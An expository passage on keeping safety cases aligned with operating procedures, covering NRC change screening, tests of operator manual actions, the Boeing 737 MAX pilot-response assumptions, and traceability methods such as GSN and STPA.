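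The agency gave three reasons. First, an operator's mistake in the extra steps would have a negligible effect on the accident, because the system neither limited the accident nor maintained any critical safety function. Second, if the equipment failed, the crew could still respond to the accident and take samples by other methods. Third, misusing the system would not reduce the margin of safety.

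Both owners had added manual steps, so the number of steps does not explain the different answers. At Salem, the core's water supply depended on the steps, whereas a mistake in the sampling steps would deprive the staff of one of several sources of information. Staff also had much less time at Salem, where the shortest changeover had to be finished in minutes, while US requirements generally allowed about three hours to take and analyse a sample.

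The NRC's reasons do not cover the person who carries out the steps. If a technician spends an extra ten minutes on the sampling system, someone else may have to do the technician's other work. A screener should check whether that work includes an action credited in the safety analysis, because a step that is harmless in itself can use up the time available for an important one.

### Similar rules elsewhere

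The US Department of Energy kept the term "unreviewed safety question" for its own nuclear facilities, which include Los Alamos and WIPP. Its rule, in 10 CFR 830, closely follows the NRC's old three-part test but adds another ground, that the existing safety analysis may not be bounding or may be otherwise inadequate. A contractor who discovers such a flaw must make the facility safe, notify the department and evaluate the problem, even if nobody has proposed a change. The process can therefore catch a divergence that began years earlier.

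US plants that handle large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals follow 29 CFR 1910.119, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's process-safety rule. Its management-of-change section requires a company to review changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, except when it replaces a part with an equivalent one. Before making the change, the company must address the technical reason for it, its effect on safety and health, any revisions to operating procedures, who must authorise it and how long it will last. The company must also train the affected workers before start-up.

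This covers more changes than the NRC's rule because it does not depend on what a safety report describes. However, the company normally approves its own changes. The question about duration is useful for temporary workarounds. The company must also certify every year that its operating procedures are current and accurate.

Under the standard licence conditions for British nuclear sites, Condition 22 requires the licensee to control modifications that may affect safety and to classify them by safety significance. It also allows the Office for Nuclear Regulation to withhold consent for a modification. Condition 24 requires written instructions for operations that may affect safety, and arrangements for preparing, reviewing and amending those instructions. A British screener therefore has to decide whether a change affects safety and how significant it is, and the licensee can give the most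 significant changes the heaviest review.

### Changes that get past the screener

Some changes escape screening simply because nobody submits them. JCO's managers withheld a procedure they expected the regulator to reject. In other cases, nobody realises that anything has changed, because the change began as a training handout or a habit on one shift. When the NRC revised its rule, one commenter asked it to state that the requirements covered only "proposed" changes, not "de facto" ones. An owner can screen a de facto change only after somebody discovers it.

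Another organisation may also make the change. When Los Alamos switched to wheat litter, WIPP's staff had no change of their own to screen. Their process could have caught the switch only if Los Alamos had been required to tell them about changes to its packing instructions.

Other errors arise when a screener compares a change only with the text of the safety report. The April 1979 instruction to keep the reactor coolant pumps running conflicted with an assumption in the accident calculations, but it did not necessarily contradict any operator action written in a plant's report. A screener searching the report for "stop the pumps" could have missed the conflict. Checking the pump assumptions in each accident calculation would have been more useful.

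The report may also be out of date, as it was at Salem, where the owner had never added the semi-automatic changeover approved in 1989. Under the current rule, screeners must treat analyses done for licence amendments since the last update as part of the report. This helps between updates, but it offers less protection when an owner leaves something out of successive updates, because the omitted material then predates the last update.

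Screeners can also study the equipment carefully and overlook the people who will operate it. NRC's *EA-97-160* (1997) describes this mistake by Salem's owner at Hope Creek, a neighbouring reactor. In April 1994 the owner installed a pipe with two valves between two loops of a cooling system, to give operators more options when the reactor was shut down. The screeners recognised that the pipe weakened the physical separation between the loops, and they checked for flooding, but they did not rigorously consider what would happen if someone left the valves in the wrong position.

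The original design kept one of the two valves open while the reactor was at power. Opening the other by mistake would have joined the loops, and they could no longer have served as independent backups in a loss-of-coolant accident. Both valves had always been shut at power, but only because of an error in the system drawings. The screeners also failed to add the valves to a required monthly check, so nobody made that check for over twenty months.

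In March 1995 the owner required both valves to stay shut at power. Citing NSAC-125, it later argued that because both valves would have to be mispositioned, the mistake was several orders of magnitude less likely than similar conditions in the safety analysis report, and therefore not credible. The NRC replied that the arrangement still created the possibility of a new kind of malfunction. The owner's argument would be stronger today, because under NEI 96-07 screeners consider only malfunctions about as likely as those already in the report. It still would not justify the 1994 design, in which a single error could cause the malfunction.

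### Small changes that add up

A procedure can pass every screening and still end up outside the safety analysis. In a hypothetical example, a crew has 510 seconds for a changeover that takes 450. Over several years, the owner makes seven edits that add ten seconds each. Each edit lengthens the work by about 2 per cent, which looks minimal, but the seventh brings the total to 520 seconds, ten more than the crew has.

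If each approved change can worsen some quantity by up to ε, then n changes can worsen it by up to nε. Comparing each version only with the previous one limits the effect of each change but not the total effect. To limit the total, the screener also has to compare the new version with the one the analysts last evaluated.

NEI 96-07 limits each change to using up at most 10 per cent of the gap between the currently calculated radiation dose and the regulatory limit, so the allowance shrinks as the gap does. After n changes, at least 0.9ⁿ of the original gap remains. Seven changes can use up just over half of it, but no number of changes can close it, and a stricter guideline value may stop the increases earlier. An owner could apply the same idea to a time budget, although procedure writers would find a fixed reserve of, say, one minute easier to check.

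The NRC's rule makes it hard to assess the combined effect of past procedure changes. Screeners work from the report as updated, including changes the owner has already accepted, so the baseline moves each time. Owners must keep records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, but records of procedure changes for only five years. A reviewer who wants to know how a fifteen-year-old procedure became so long may find the latest version but few of the reasons for it. The summaries sent to the NRC help, but they describe changes only briefly and omit those the owner decided did not need the full evaluation.

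Evaluating changes together can hide an increase in risk. Several commenters on the 1999 revision wanted to group changes that depended on one another, addressed the same issue or belonged to one project. This makes sense for a new valve and its operating instruction, since neither works alone. But an owner free to group any changes could pair a more reliable pump with a riskier manual step and report no overall increase in risk. It is safer to evaluate the manual step separately and then check the total against the original analysis.

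### Heavy screening and useful fixes

Screening can also delay or prevent improvements. If clarifying a confusing instruction takes weeks of paperwork, the author may leave it as it is. Commenters on the 1999 revision complained that even trivial additions to a procedure might need an evaluation. The final rule reduces that problem by covering only changes that affect design functions. Heavy screening could also encourage people to avoid the process, as JCO's managers did.

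The NRC makes a similar argument about calculation methods in its July 2026 proposal for reactor licensing. It says modern computer models can be more accurate than the old ones in safety reports. But adopting one may require a licence amendment because it departs from the method described in the report, and this can discourage owners from using better tools. Neither argument includes a count of the fixes that owners abandoned. The NRC expects the whole package to save $1.86 billion, but most of the package has nothing to do with change screening.

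More direct evidence supports strict screening of manual steps that replace automatic ones. In 1997 the NRC reported that owners had recently been making more of these substitutions, often without adequately considering human performance. In the staff's experience, many of the proposed changes did need approval. Owners were evidently too optimistic about their own operators to judge these changes reliably.

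The version of 10 CFR 50.59 in force in July 2026 dates from December 2024 and still contains all eight criteria. The proposal would change how owners apply three of them. For the criteria on accident frequency and equipment malfunction, an owner could use a probabilistic risk assessment to calculate how much a change raises the yearly frequency of core damage and of a large early release of radioactivity. This kind of model combines the chances of many equipment failures and human errors. The owner would also have to maintain safety margins and layers of backup protection. Owners could also switch calculation methods without case-by-case approval if the NRC had approved their programme for testing models.

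A risk assessment could direct attention to the right steps. At Salem, the owner's study had already ranked the changeover among the riskiest operator actions. However, looking only at total risk can miss a large effect on one safety function. Suppose failures of one pump contribute 4 core-damage accidents per 10 million years to a total of 200, and a new manual step makes the pump three times as likely to fail. Under NEI 96-07, a threefold increase is more than minimal. But the total rises by only 8 accidents per 10 million years, or 4 per cent, and under the NRC's existing risk guidance an increase of less than one per million years is very small.

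Under the proposal, the other criteria would still apply, so such a change might need approval if it created a malfunction with a different result. The risk model would also have to cover the change fully, so an owner would have to add any missing step to the model before using its result, and doing so is useful in itself.

Comments on the proposal were due by 31 August, according to *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (Nuclear News, 2026). The changes were apparently still pending in October 2026, when the NRC issued a different rule and called it the first major change to its reactor regulations after a presidential order to speed up licensing. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) describes a separate package that would reduce routine reporting and recordkeeping. If such cuts applied to records of procedure changes, accumulated changes would become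 even harder to trace.

Graded review would address much of the complaint about paperwork. An owner could let a trained colleague approve a wording change that affects no credited action, backup equipment or time budget, and require a full evaluation only for changes that affect any of these. The Salem and sampling cases support this division, since both owners added manual steps but only one put core cooling at risk. An urgent fix could get a quick provisional review and an expiry date, with the full evaluation due before it expires.

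Grading does not protect against a screener who assigns the wrong grade. Salem's owner carried out the more demanding evaluation and still reached the wrong answer. After the Hope Creek violation, the same company gave its engineers more training and introduced independent peer review of its safety evaluations. A second reviewer is most useful for changes that the first has marked as minor, because they may get no other review.

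Regulators may have less capacity to catch such mistakes in future. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports cuts and unusually high attrition at the NRC, and Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost very senior and experienced people. This strengthens the case for sparing the NRC trivial reviews. It also means an owner's wrong "no" could go undetected for longer than the year inspectors took to find the one at Salem.

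## Testing whether people can carry out a manual step

A safety case that credits a manual step needs evidence from trials that cover the whole action under conditions close to those of the accident. Salem's simulator trials did not provide that evidence.

### What counts as part of the action

The NRC's most detailed guidance on such trials concerns fires, and it grew out of a divergence between safety cases and procedures. In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant damaged cables for both the main and the backup shutdown equipment. The NRC then required plant owners to separate such cables by distance or fire barriers. In the early 1990s, a widely used barrier material called Thermo-Lag was found not to withstand fire for as long as the rules required. Inspectors later found that some owners had not replaced it or moved the cables. Without the NRC's approval, these owners planned instead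 to send operators to work valves and circuit breakers by hand. When the agency objected in 2002, the Nuclear Energy Institute replied that the practice was widespread and predated the problems with Thermo-Lag.

The NRC began writing a rule to permit some of these actions, then abandoned it because it would have eliminated few individual applications. In 2007 it published the criteria in a guide for its reviewers, *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852).

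In this guide, an action begins with somebody detecting the signal, diagnosing what it means and deciding to act. An operator then collects any keys, tools or protective clothing, travels to the equipment, carries out the step and confirms that it worked. The time budget starts at the signal, so a trial that starts with the operator already at the equipment measures only the end of the action.

The guide also separates preventive actions from reactive ones. Operators take preventive actions as soon as they know where the fire is, and reactive actions after something has gone wrong, such as a valve closing because the fire damaged its cable. The failure could happen at any time, so analysts have to assume it happens when the crew would have the least time to respond. If the fire can reach the equipment before a preventive action is complete, the trial should also include the time needed to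 undo the damage.

### Feasible and reliable actions

An action is feasible if a crew can complete it within the time available. It is reliable if different crews can do so repeatedly, under somewhat varying conditions, with a high success rate. According to the NRC, one success in three attempts shows that an action is feasible but not that it is reliable.

To show that a manual action is feasible, the owner has one established crew demonstrate it. The owner should pick the crew at random, not only from those that have just had training. Tools should be in their usual places, and nobody should loosen a valve handwheel beforehand if it tends to be stiff. The operators should start from wherever their normal work might take them. They cannot also belong to the fire brigade for the same fire, because they would have two jobs at once.

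Even a careful demonstration will probably not include real smoke, hoses across the floor or a crowd of people shouting instructions. People also differ in strength, in how they react to time pressure and in how well they work in a breathing mask. The NRC therefore wants extra time on top of the demonstrated time. It generally gives no credit for an action where smoke could seriously affect visibility.

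The owner should periodically repeat demonstrations of complex actions, because somebody may have blocked a route or changed the equipment since the last one.

### Why the average time is misleading

Suppose operators must shut a valve in another building within 20 minutes of an alarm. Ten crews try it in a full trial and take 14, 15, 15, 16, 16, 17, 18, 19, 24 and 26 minutes. The table breaks down the action for one of the 16-minute crews and for the slowest crew. All the crew times, including those in the table, are invented.

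| Part of the action | 16-minute crew (minutes) | Slowest crew (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 | 2 |
| Diagnosis | 4 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 2 |
| Travel | 4 | 5 |
| Execution | 5 | 6 |
| Confirmation | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 16 | 26 |

The ten trials averaged 18 minutes, which is within the budget, but two of the ten crews failed. Only one crew is on shift when the accident happens, and another crew's faster time in training doesn't help it. The same is true of any team on call, including people who review alerts from an AI system.

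The two crews in the table finished ten minutes apart, and seven minutes of that gap arose before anyone set off for the valve. If an instructor had begun the trial by telling the crews which valve to shut, the slowest crew would have looked only three minutes slower than the other. The trials may also have left out breathing gear. If it adds two minutes, three crews miss the deadline and a fourth meets it with no time to spare.

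Ten successes out of ten would not show that people can carry out a step reliably either. If a step fails one time in four, ten independent trials will still all succeed about 6 per cent of the time. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a step fails no more than once in 100 attempts would take 299 trials without a failure (0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05), and an owner is unlikely to run that many for one valve.

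### Extra time as a substitute for a success rate

In 2004 the NRC asked a panel of six specialists how much extra time would give high confidence in a low probability of failure. The agency had searched for suitable data and found none, so the panel went through examples step by step and estimated how much longer each step might take in a real fire.

In one example, two operators had to protect a cooling system while the control room switched from one set of equipment to the other. The demonstration took 24 minutes, and the specialists estimated 28 to 46 minutes for a real fire. In a harder version, an operator had to reopen three valves that had already closed by mistake. The demonstration was assumed to take 32 minutes, and the panel's additions raised the estimate to between 43 and 60 minutes.

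The panel agreed that the time available should be at least twice the demonstrated time, partly to let operators correct a mistake. In the invented example, a crew that demonstrated the step in 16 minutes would need at least 32 minutes available. That would also have been enough for the slowest crew, with six minutes left for delays caused by smoke and breathing gear.

The factor of two is the judgement of six people who worked through only a few examples. The NRC published it to illustrate their reasoning and told analysts that they need not always use it. It is still a better test than comparing the time available with an average time, because it allows for slow crews and bad conditions. The agency doubted that such a pass-or-fail analysis would always be possible for a complex action with only tens of minutes available.

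Asking operators how long they would take is a weaker substitute for a trial. Choi, Kang and Jung (2024) interviewed operators to gather times for fire actions at a reference plant in a Korean risk study. Interviews can cover actions that would be unsafe to rehearse in a running plant, but the NRC's guide warns that operators sometimes underestimate their own times.

### The nine matters in Notice 97-78

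Time is only part of what the NRC examines when an owner wants credit for a manual action. In the 1997 notice that described the Salem and Prairie Island changes, the NRC listed nine matters that its reviews typically cover:

1. The specific actions that operators must take.
2. The harsh conditions they may meet, such as heat or radiation.
3. Their routes to and from the equipment.
4. The written procedure for the action.
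5. The training and any qualifications they need.
6. Any extra people or equipment they need.
7. The information that tells the control room staff that the action is necessary, and later that it has worked.
8. Whether operators could recover from credible errors, and how long that would take.
9. How much the action matters to the plant's overall risk.

A crew could do well in a timed trial and still not realise which step it needs when the instruments are wrong or several alarms sound at once. Reviewers therefore have to ask what the operators will see and hear, as well as what they will do.

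### Standard response times and their missing basis

Before there is a crew to test, a designer has to decide whether an action can be manual. The American Nuclear Society (ANS) wrote a standard for this decision, ANSI/ANS-58.8. Its 1994 edition, *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, sets minimum times that a design must allow for an operator action before the safety analysis can credit it. If the design allows less, the plant needs an automatic system or a design change. The minimums are meant to be longer than operators need, and ANS says they are not a basis for setting times in procedures or training.

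In addition to the time limits, the standard requires that one mistaken manipulation must not take the plant outside its design requirements. If turning the wrong switch would wreck the only working pump, the action would be unacceptable even with an hour to spare, because extra time would not restore the pump.

The NRC considered using the standard to close an old question about which operator actions to automate. According to NRC's *Item B-17*, the agency raised the question in 1978 and estimated the benefits of automation in 1982. For that estimate, the agency assumed that trained operators fail about once in 100 attempts in the stressful early part of an accident and once in 1,000 later on, while automatic controls fail once in 10,000. On these assumptions, an operator is 100 times as likely to fail as automatic controls early in an accident. The staff's estimate for stopping the reactor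 coolant pumps was only about six times. The two estimates concern different actions, and neither is precise enough to serve as a measured human error rate. The NRC acknowledged that a more specific analysis could change its comparison of benefits and costs by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction.

In 1995 the staff proposed to close the question by endorsing the standard. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards opposed this in *Proposed Final Regulatory Guide 1.164* (1995). It found no technical basis for the minimum times, and comparisons with simulator exercises did not show that the times were suitably cautious. Three members also objected to the staff's use of results from the Operator Reliability Experiments, a set of simulator studies. Nobody had independently reviewed the experiments, and the staff had not had access to the data.

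The NRC issued a new draft the following year and, in *Draft Regulatory Guide; Issuance, Availability* (1996), asked the public to comment on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' objections. It later closed the question without using the standard. The staff argued that better training, simulators, symptom-based procedures and plant risk studies had already dealt with the concern. The committee agreed in its *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000), but still wanted to see the staff's evaluation of the standard before any endorsement.

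Meanwhile, NRC reviewers were using the 1984 edition as guidance on individual changes. In later work on fires, the agency also found that the standard lacked a clear technical basis, but judged its times probably too cautious for most of the actions in question. The committee had feared they were not cautious enough. Both could be right, since a general time may be too short for one action and too long for another, but a designer cannot tell which without the underlying data.

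The current edition, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019, reaffirmed October 2024), covers methods for calculating, validating and tracking the time limits of manual actions. Tracking is particularly useful against divergence, because a crew's time in a trial is weak evidence of how long the procedure takes after several steps have been added.

### Matching the review to the risk

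Full trials of every manual step would take more time than plants and regulators have. The NRC's *Guidance for the Review of Changes to Human Actions* (NUREG-1764) therefore sorts actions into three levels of risk. Reviewers examine high-risk actions in detail, including staffing, training, procedures and tests of the design. Medium-risk actions get a lighter review, and low-risk actions get little or none.

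If the owner has supplied a risk study, the sorting takes four steps. Reviewers first assess the risk of the whole plant change, then the risk of the human action within it. Next, they consider factors the risk model cannot quantify, such as how well the design supports the task. Finally, they combine the results and choose a level.

In the second step, reviewers assume that people always fail at the action, setting the probability of failure to 1. Suppose a plant's risk model predicts 20 core-damage accidents per million years, and one of these involves operators missing the action, which they do 1 per cent of the time. If they always missed it, accidents of that kind would rise from 1 to 100 and the total from 20 to 119, about six times as many. Reviewers also look at the action's share of the present risk, which here is one accident in 20, or 5 per cent. This share makes the action look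 unimportant only because the model assumes that operators nearly always succeed.

With this method, analysts can decide how closely to examine an action before they settle its error rate. The method is less suited to steps that do harm when people carry them out. For example, setting the failure probability to 1 shows what happens if nobody stops the reactor coolant pumps, but the risk model has to include stopping them 20 minutes late as a separate event.

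NUREG-1764 also considers how long a change will last, so a temporary step can count as less risky than a permanent one. That makes sense only if the step ends on time, which is far from certain for a workaround with no expiry date. *Important Human Actions for Advanced Reactors* (2025) still cites the guide when discussing which human actions matter in new reactor designs.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

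The safety assessment for the Boeing 737 MAX relied on a response from the pilots, but the tests left out much of what made that response difficult. Pilots adjust, or trim, the stabiliser, a movable surface on the tail, to keep the nose level without constant pressure on the controls. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). In manual flight with the wing flaps up, MCAS trimmed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. One faulty sensor was enough to activate it.

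Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. But if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS trimmed the nose down again five seconds after they released the switches.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined Boeing's hazard assessment after two MAX aircraft crashed. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) sets out four assumptions about the crew:

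- Pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could counter it with normal use of the controls, without a specific procedure.
- Doing so would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would immediately trim away any heavy force on the controls.
- Trained pilots would follow the procedure they had memorised for the failure.

Boeing applied these assumptions to all its models, and they were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approved the aircraft. According to NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training*, the Indonesian investigation found that Boeing had assumed pilots would react within three seconds.

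On this basis Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS as "major", two levels below the most severe rating. ThePrint reports that this rating spared the company an extensive analysis of how such a failure would unfold. Assuming the response therefore led Boeing to do less of the analysis that might have shown the assumption was wrong.

Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. But it did not simulate the faulty sensor, which would also have set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and a stall warning that shakes the control column. The pilots in the tests therefore had only one problem to diagnose, unlike the crews in the accidents, who faced several apparent problems with one hidden cause.

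Boeing also changed the design during development. In March 2016 it decided to revise MCAS for flight at lower speeds, and the system's maximum command rose to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement, according to the Indonesian report as quoted by AirInsight. Pilots evaluated the hazard again in a simulator, and the rating stayed the same. Repeating the evaluation was the right response, but it could not expose a problem that the test method left out.

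### The procedure after the first crash

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew in Indonesia met the fault and survived. They needed several minutes and the help of a third pilot in the cockpit to respond properly. The captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor, reconnected it, saw the problem return and disconnected it again. The crew then trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

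A different crew flew the same aircraft the next day. After they retracted the flaps for the last time, MCAS trimmed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew countered each movement until the last few, which they only partly reversed. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. NDTV reports that both crews took about eight seconds to respond at first, nearly three times as long as Boeing had assumed.

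On 7 November 2018 the FAA issued Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2018-23-51, which gave airlines three days to revise their flight manuals. It referred crews to the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser and described the misleading alerts that might accompany a runaway. Crews were to disengage the autopilot and control the aircraft with the column and electric trim. If the stabiliser kept moving, they had to use the cutout switches and then trim by hand with the wheel beside each seat.

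The order of these actions mattered a great deal. A note in the directive said that pilots could use electric trim to relieve the force on the column before using the cutout switches, but it did not require this step or explain how hard the wheel might be to turn if they skipped it.

### Trimming by hand at high speed

On 10 March 2019, a faulty sensor reading activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 shortly after take-off. According to the NTSB, the captain partly reversed the first nose-down movement and fully reversed the second, but the nose was still trimmed too low. The crew then discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data indicate that they used them.

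This stopped MCAS, but it also removed the electric trim. The pilots had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary account of the cockpit recording, the first officer tried to trim by hand and said it was not working. The engines were still at take-off power, and the aircraft had exceeded its maximum operating speed of 340 knots. The force of the air on the tail rises roughly with the square of the speed, and pulling on the column adds to the load on the trim wheel.

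About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder showed two brief nose-up movements by electric trim, which suggests that the crew had turned the motor back on. MCAS trimmed the nose down again five seconds later, and all 157 people on board died in the crash.

Using the cutout switches could therefore save the aircraft or leave the crew in serious trouble, depending on its speed and trim. The surviving Lion Air crew had shown that hand trimming could work, but they had countered several MCAS movements with electric trim before relying on the trim wheel. Their success was weak evidence that a crew could trim by hand in a badly trimmed aircraft at higher speed.

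### Where the investigators disagree

Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, attributed the crash to repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, which it said made the aircraft unrecoverable. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the cause, but argued in its published comments that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures available at the time, and that the airline had not prepared its pilots properly. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, also thought the report paid too little attention to the crew's performance.

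The two sides also disagreed about why the sensor failed. The Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault, while the NTSB concluded that an object, probably a bird, had struck it. The cause affects who was responsible, but the hazard assessment had to cover a false reading in either case.

The Indonesian investigators spread responsibility more widely in their report on the first crash. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, counts nine contributing factors in that report.

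The NTSB claims that the Ethiopian crew could have recovered, which would make recovery feasible, but Boeing's "major" rating depended on pilots responding reliably. Of the three crews known to have met the fault in these events, one landed safely. The NRC uses the same proportion to illustrate an action that is feasible but not shown to be reliable. Three flights are too few to estimate a success rate, and better training might have improved it. Even if the NTSB is right about the crew, the assessment relied on a response that its tests had not shown pilots could make amid the other alerts.

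The NTSB's 2019 criticism of the assessment supports the same conclusion. The agency found that FAA guidance let manufacturers assume how pilots would respond without clearly telling the manufacturers to consider several alerts at once. It made seven recommendations to the FAA and called for more robust methods of checking such assumptions.

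## Linking safety claims to procedure steps and monitoring them

A successful trial supports a safety case only as long as crews keep using the procedure they tested. The next full review of the case may be ten years away, and until then anyone who edits the procedure needs to know which steps the case relies on. In *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), ONR asks for an "auditable and visible route" from the safety case to the working documents and on to the plant. When the owner updates the case, ONR expects it to amend the procedures and training to match.

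### Tracing claims to steps

Traceability means being able to follow recorded links from a claim to whatever it depends on, and back. Each claim is recorded with its assumptions, each assumption with the procedure steps that uphold it, and each of those steps with the claim it supports.

Suppose an invented plant has an emergency procedure with five steps:

1. Stop all the reactor coolant pumps.
2. Check that both injection pumps are running.
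3. When the tank's low-level alarm sounds, open the valves from the sump (3 minutes).
4. Close the valves from the tank (2.5 minutes).
5. Check that both injection pumps are drawing from the sump (1.5 minutes).

The plant's safety case makes three claims that depend on these steps.

| Claim | Assumption | Steps that uphold it |
|---|---|---|
| Pump stop: the coolant pumps will not stop late and uncover the fuel | The crew stops them within 2 minutes of the low-pressure signal | 1 |
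| Changeover: water keeps flowing to the core while the supply moves from tank to sump | The crew finishes within 8.5 minutes of the alarm | 3, 4, 5 |
| Backup pump: injection continues if one injection pump fails | Both injection pumps are running | 2, 5 |

The owner then worries about debris and adds a step between steps 2 and 3. When the alarm sounds, the crew must first stop one injection pump to reduce the flow through the sump screen. Stopping the pump takes three minutes.

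| Claim | Reopen it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pump stop | No | The crew stopped the coolant pumps well before the alarm. |
| Changeover | Yes | The work after the alarm now takes 10 minutes instead of 7. |
| Backup pump | Yes | Only one injection pump is running, so its failure stops injection. |

A reopened claim may still be true. Stopping a pump makes the tank drain more slowly, so the crew may have more than 8.5 minutes. If the pump stops three minutes after the alarm, water that would have lasted another 5.5 minutes has to last seven. The outflow would have to fall by about 21 per cent (1 − 5.5/7), which an engineer can check. The backup-pump claim needs a new argument, perhaps that the crew could restart the idle pump in time. Step 5 also needs rewriting, because the crew can no longer find both pumps running.

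Links between steps and claims work best for deletions and edits. If someone deletes step 2, the note beside it leads the reviewer to the backup-pump claim. A new step has no note, so the reviewer has to compare it with every assumption. The comparison is easier if each assumption lists the equipment, people and time period it involves. A search for "injection pump" would then find the backup-pump claim, and a search for work done after the alarm would find the changeover claim.

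An assumption is a warning sign if no procedure step or equipment upholds it. In a table like the one above, the pre-1979 assumption that the coolant pumps would stop early would have had an empty cell beside it.

### Notations for recording the links

Engineers have often written safety arguments as ordinary text. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) reproduces a passage from a real safety case in which clumsy sentences and cross-references make the argument hard to follow. Kelly recommends goal structuring notation (GSN), which presents the argument as a diagram. Some boxes contain goals, which are claims about the system. A strategy explains how a goal splits into smaller ones, until evidence, called a solution, can directly support each of the smallest goals. Other boxes give the context in which a goal applies.

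In GSN, the changeover claim would be a goal. The strategy would be to compare the time the crew needs with the time the tank lasts, with a smaller goal for each. Timed trials would support the goal for the crew, and a drain calculation would support the goal for the tank. Claims-arguments-evidence is a similar notation that uses the three parts into which ONR divides a safety case.

A safety case in either notation can leave out the operating procedure. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) addresses this with operational claim points, which mark where in a design argument safety depends on how people use the system. The designers state what must be true when the system is in use, and the operators supply a separate argument that it is true.

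Hawkins gives the example of an insulin pump. The designers claim it is safe in routine use as the user's guide defines it, but people may use it differently. An operational claim point therefore leads to an argument that someone has defined correct use, that users are trained, and that independent auditors check what users do. This part of the safety case stays incomplete until the pump is in service, because the training records and audit reports don't exist before then.

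### Asking how a step could go wrong

Links cannot reveal a danger that nobody has thought of. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find unsafe actions by people and machines. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. They then map who or what controls each part of the system and ask how each control action could be unsafe. The table applies these questions to stopping the reactor coolant pumps, using what the manufacturers had learned by the early 1980s.

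| Problem with the action | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Missing | In a small break, the pumps may fail later, when the system has lost too much water. |
| Wrong for the situation | In a steam generator tube rupture, the crew loses the spray that lowers the pressure gently. |
| Too early | Slightly more of the hot water turns to steam, with little effect on the fuel. |
| Too late | Nearly still steam surrounds the fuel, which may overheat. |
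| Stopped too soon | Some pumps keep running and may stop later, at a dangerous time. |

If analysts had used a method like this before 1979, they would have had to ask about the late stop, but they would still have needed many computer runs to find the dangerous period. STPA also covers steps that cause harm when taken, which reviewers can miss if they only ask what happens when the crew never acts.

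*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) proposes building the claims of a safety case directly from the results of an STPA. When the system changes, analysts would update the analysis and follow the links to the claims that need revision.

### Blocking a release until someone reviews the claims

Many software teams keep their runbooks under version control, which records who changed each line and when. They can also set the software to refuse a new version until certain people approve it. A team could use this to protect its safety claims:

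1. An engineer proposes an edit to the runbook.
2. The software reads the notes beside the changed steps and lists the claims they serve. It rejects any new step without a note.
3. It searches the assumptions for the equipment and time period that the new step involves, and adds any matching claims to the list.
4. The person responsible for each listed claim confirms that it still holds or sends it for analysis.
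5. The software releases the new version and stores these decisions with it.

This would show the team which claims to consider when screening a change, but people would still have to do the screening. The software can check that a note exists, but not that the engineer named the right claim. It also controls only the official copy of the procedure, so an engineer who finds the process too slow may work from private notes.

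To run these checks, the software must be able to find both ends of a link without help. *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) calls such links executable. It cites a survey in which nearly 65 per cent of practitioners considered managing changes to requirements a significant challenge.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a related scheme for autonomous systems. Engineers tag claims that lack some evidence or need monitoring, then revisit them after a software update or persistent alert. Software can repeat the checks that take little effort, while people review the highest-stakes claims.

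One difficulty is deciding which claims a change should reopen. The backup-pump claim in the example supports the claim that the plant meets the single-failure criterion, which supports the claim that the plant is safe. If reopening a claim also reopened every claim it supports, every edit would reopen the claim that the plant is safe.

*Safety Case Maintenance* (Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, 2021) reviewed 65 papers from 2000 to 2020 that described 26 approaches to maintaining safety cases. It assessed that 17 of the approaches could flag parts of the case that a change had not invalidated. Only eight automatically traced a change to parts it affected indirectly, and only two measured the size of the effect. The review's ten kinds of change include requirements, system architecture and the operating environment, but it does not list operating procedures separately. It also found that engineers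 in industry were still doing this maintenance by hand.

A reviewer who receives many false alarms may start approving changes without reading them. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes a method that sorts the parts of a case into those to reuse, recheck or revise. Reviewers can then spend less time on parts that probably still hold, but only if the sorting is accurate.

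### Measuring whether a claim still holds

Even if nobody edits the procedure, crews may become slower or equipment may wear out. UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires safety performance indicators to detect such changes. The standard defines an indicator as a metric, supported by evidence, that "uses a threshold comparison to condition a claim", as quoted in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024). If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt.

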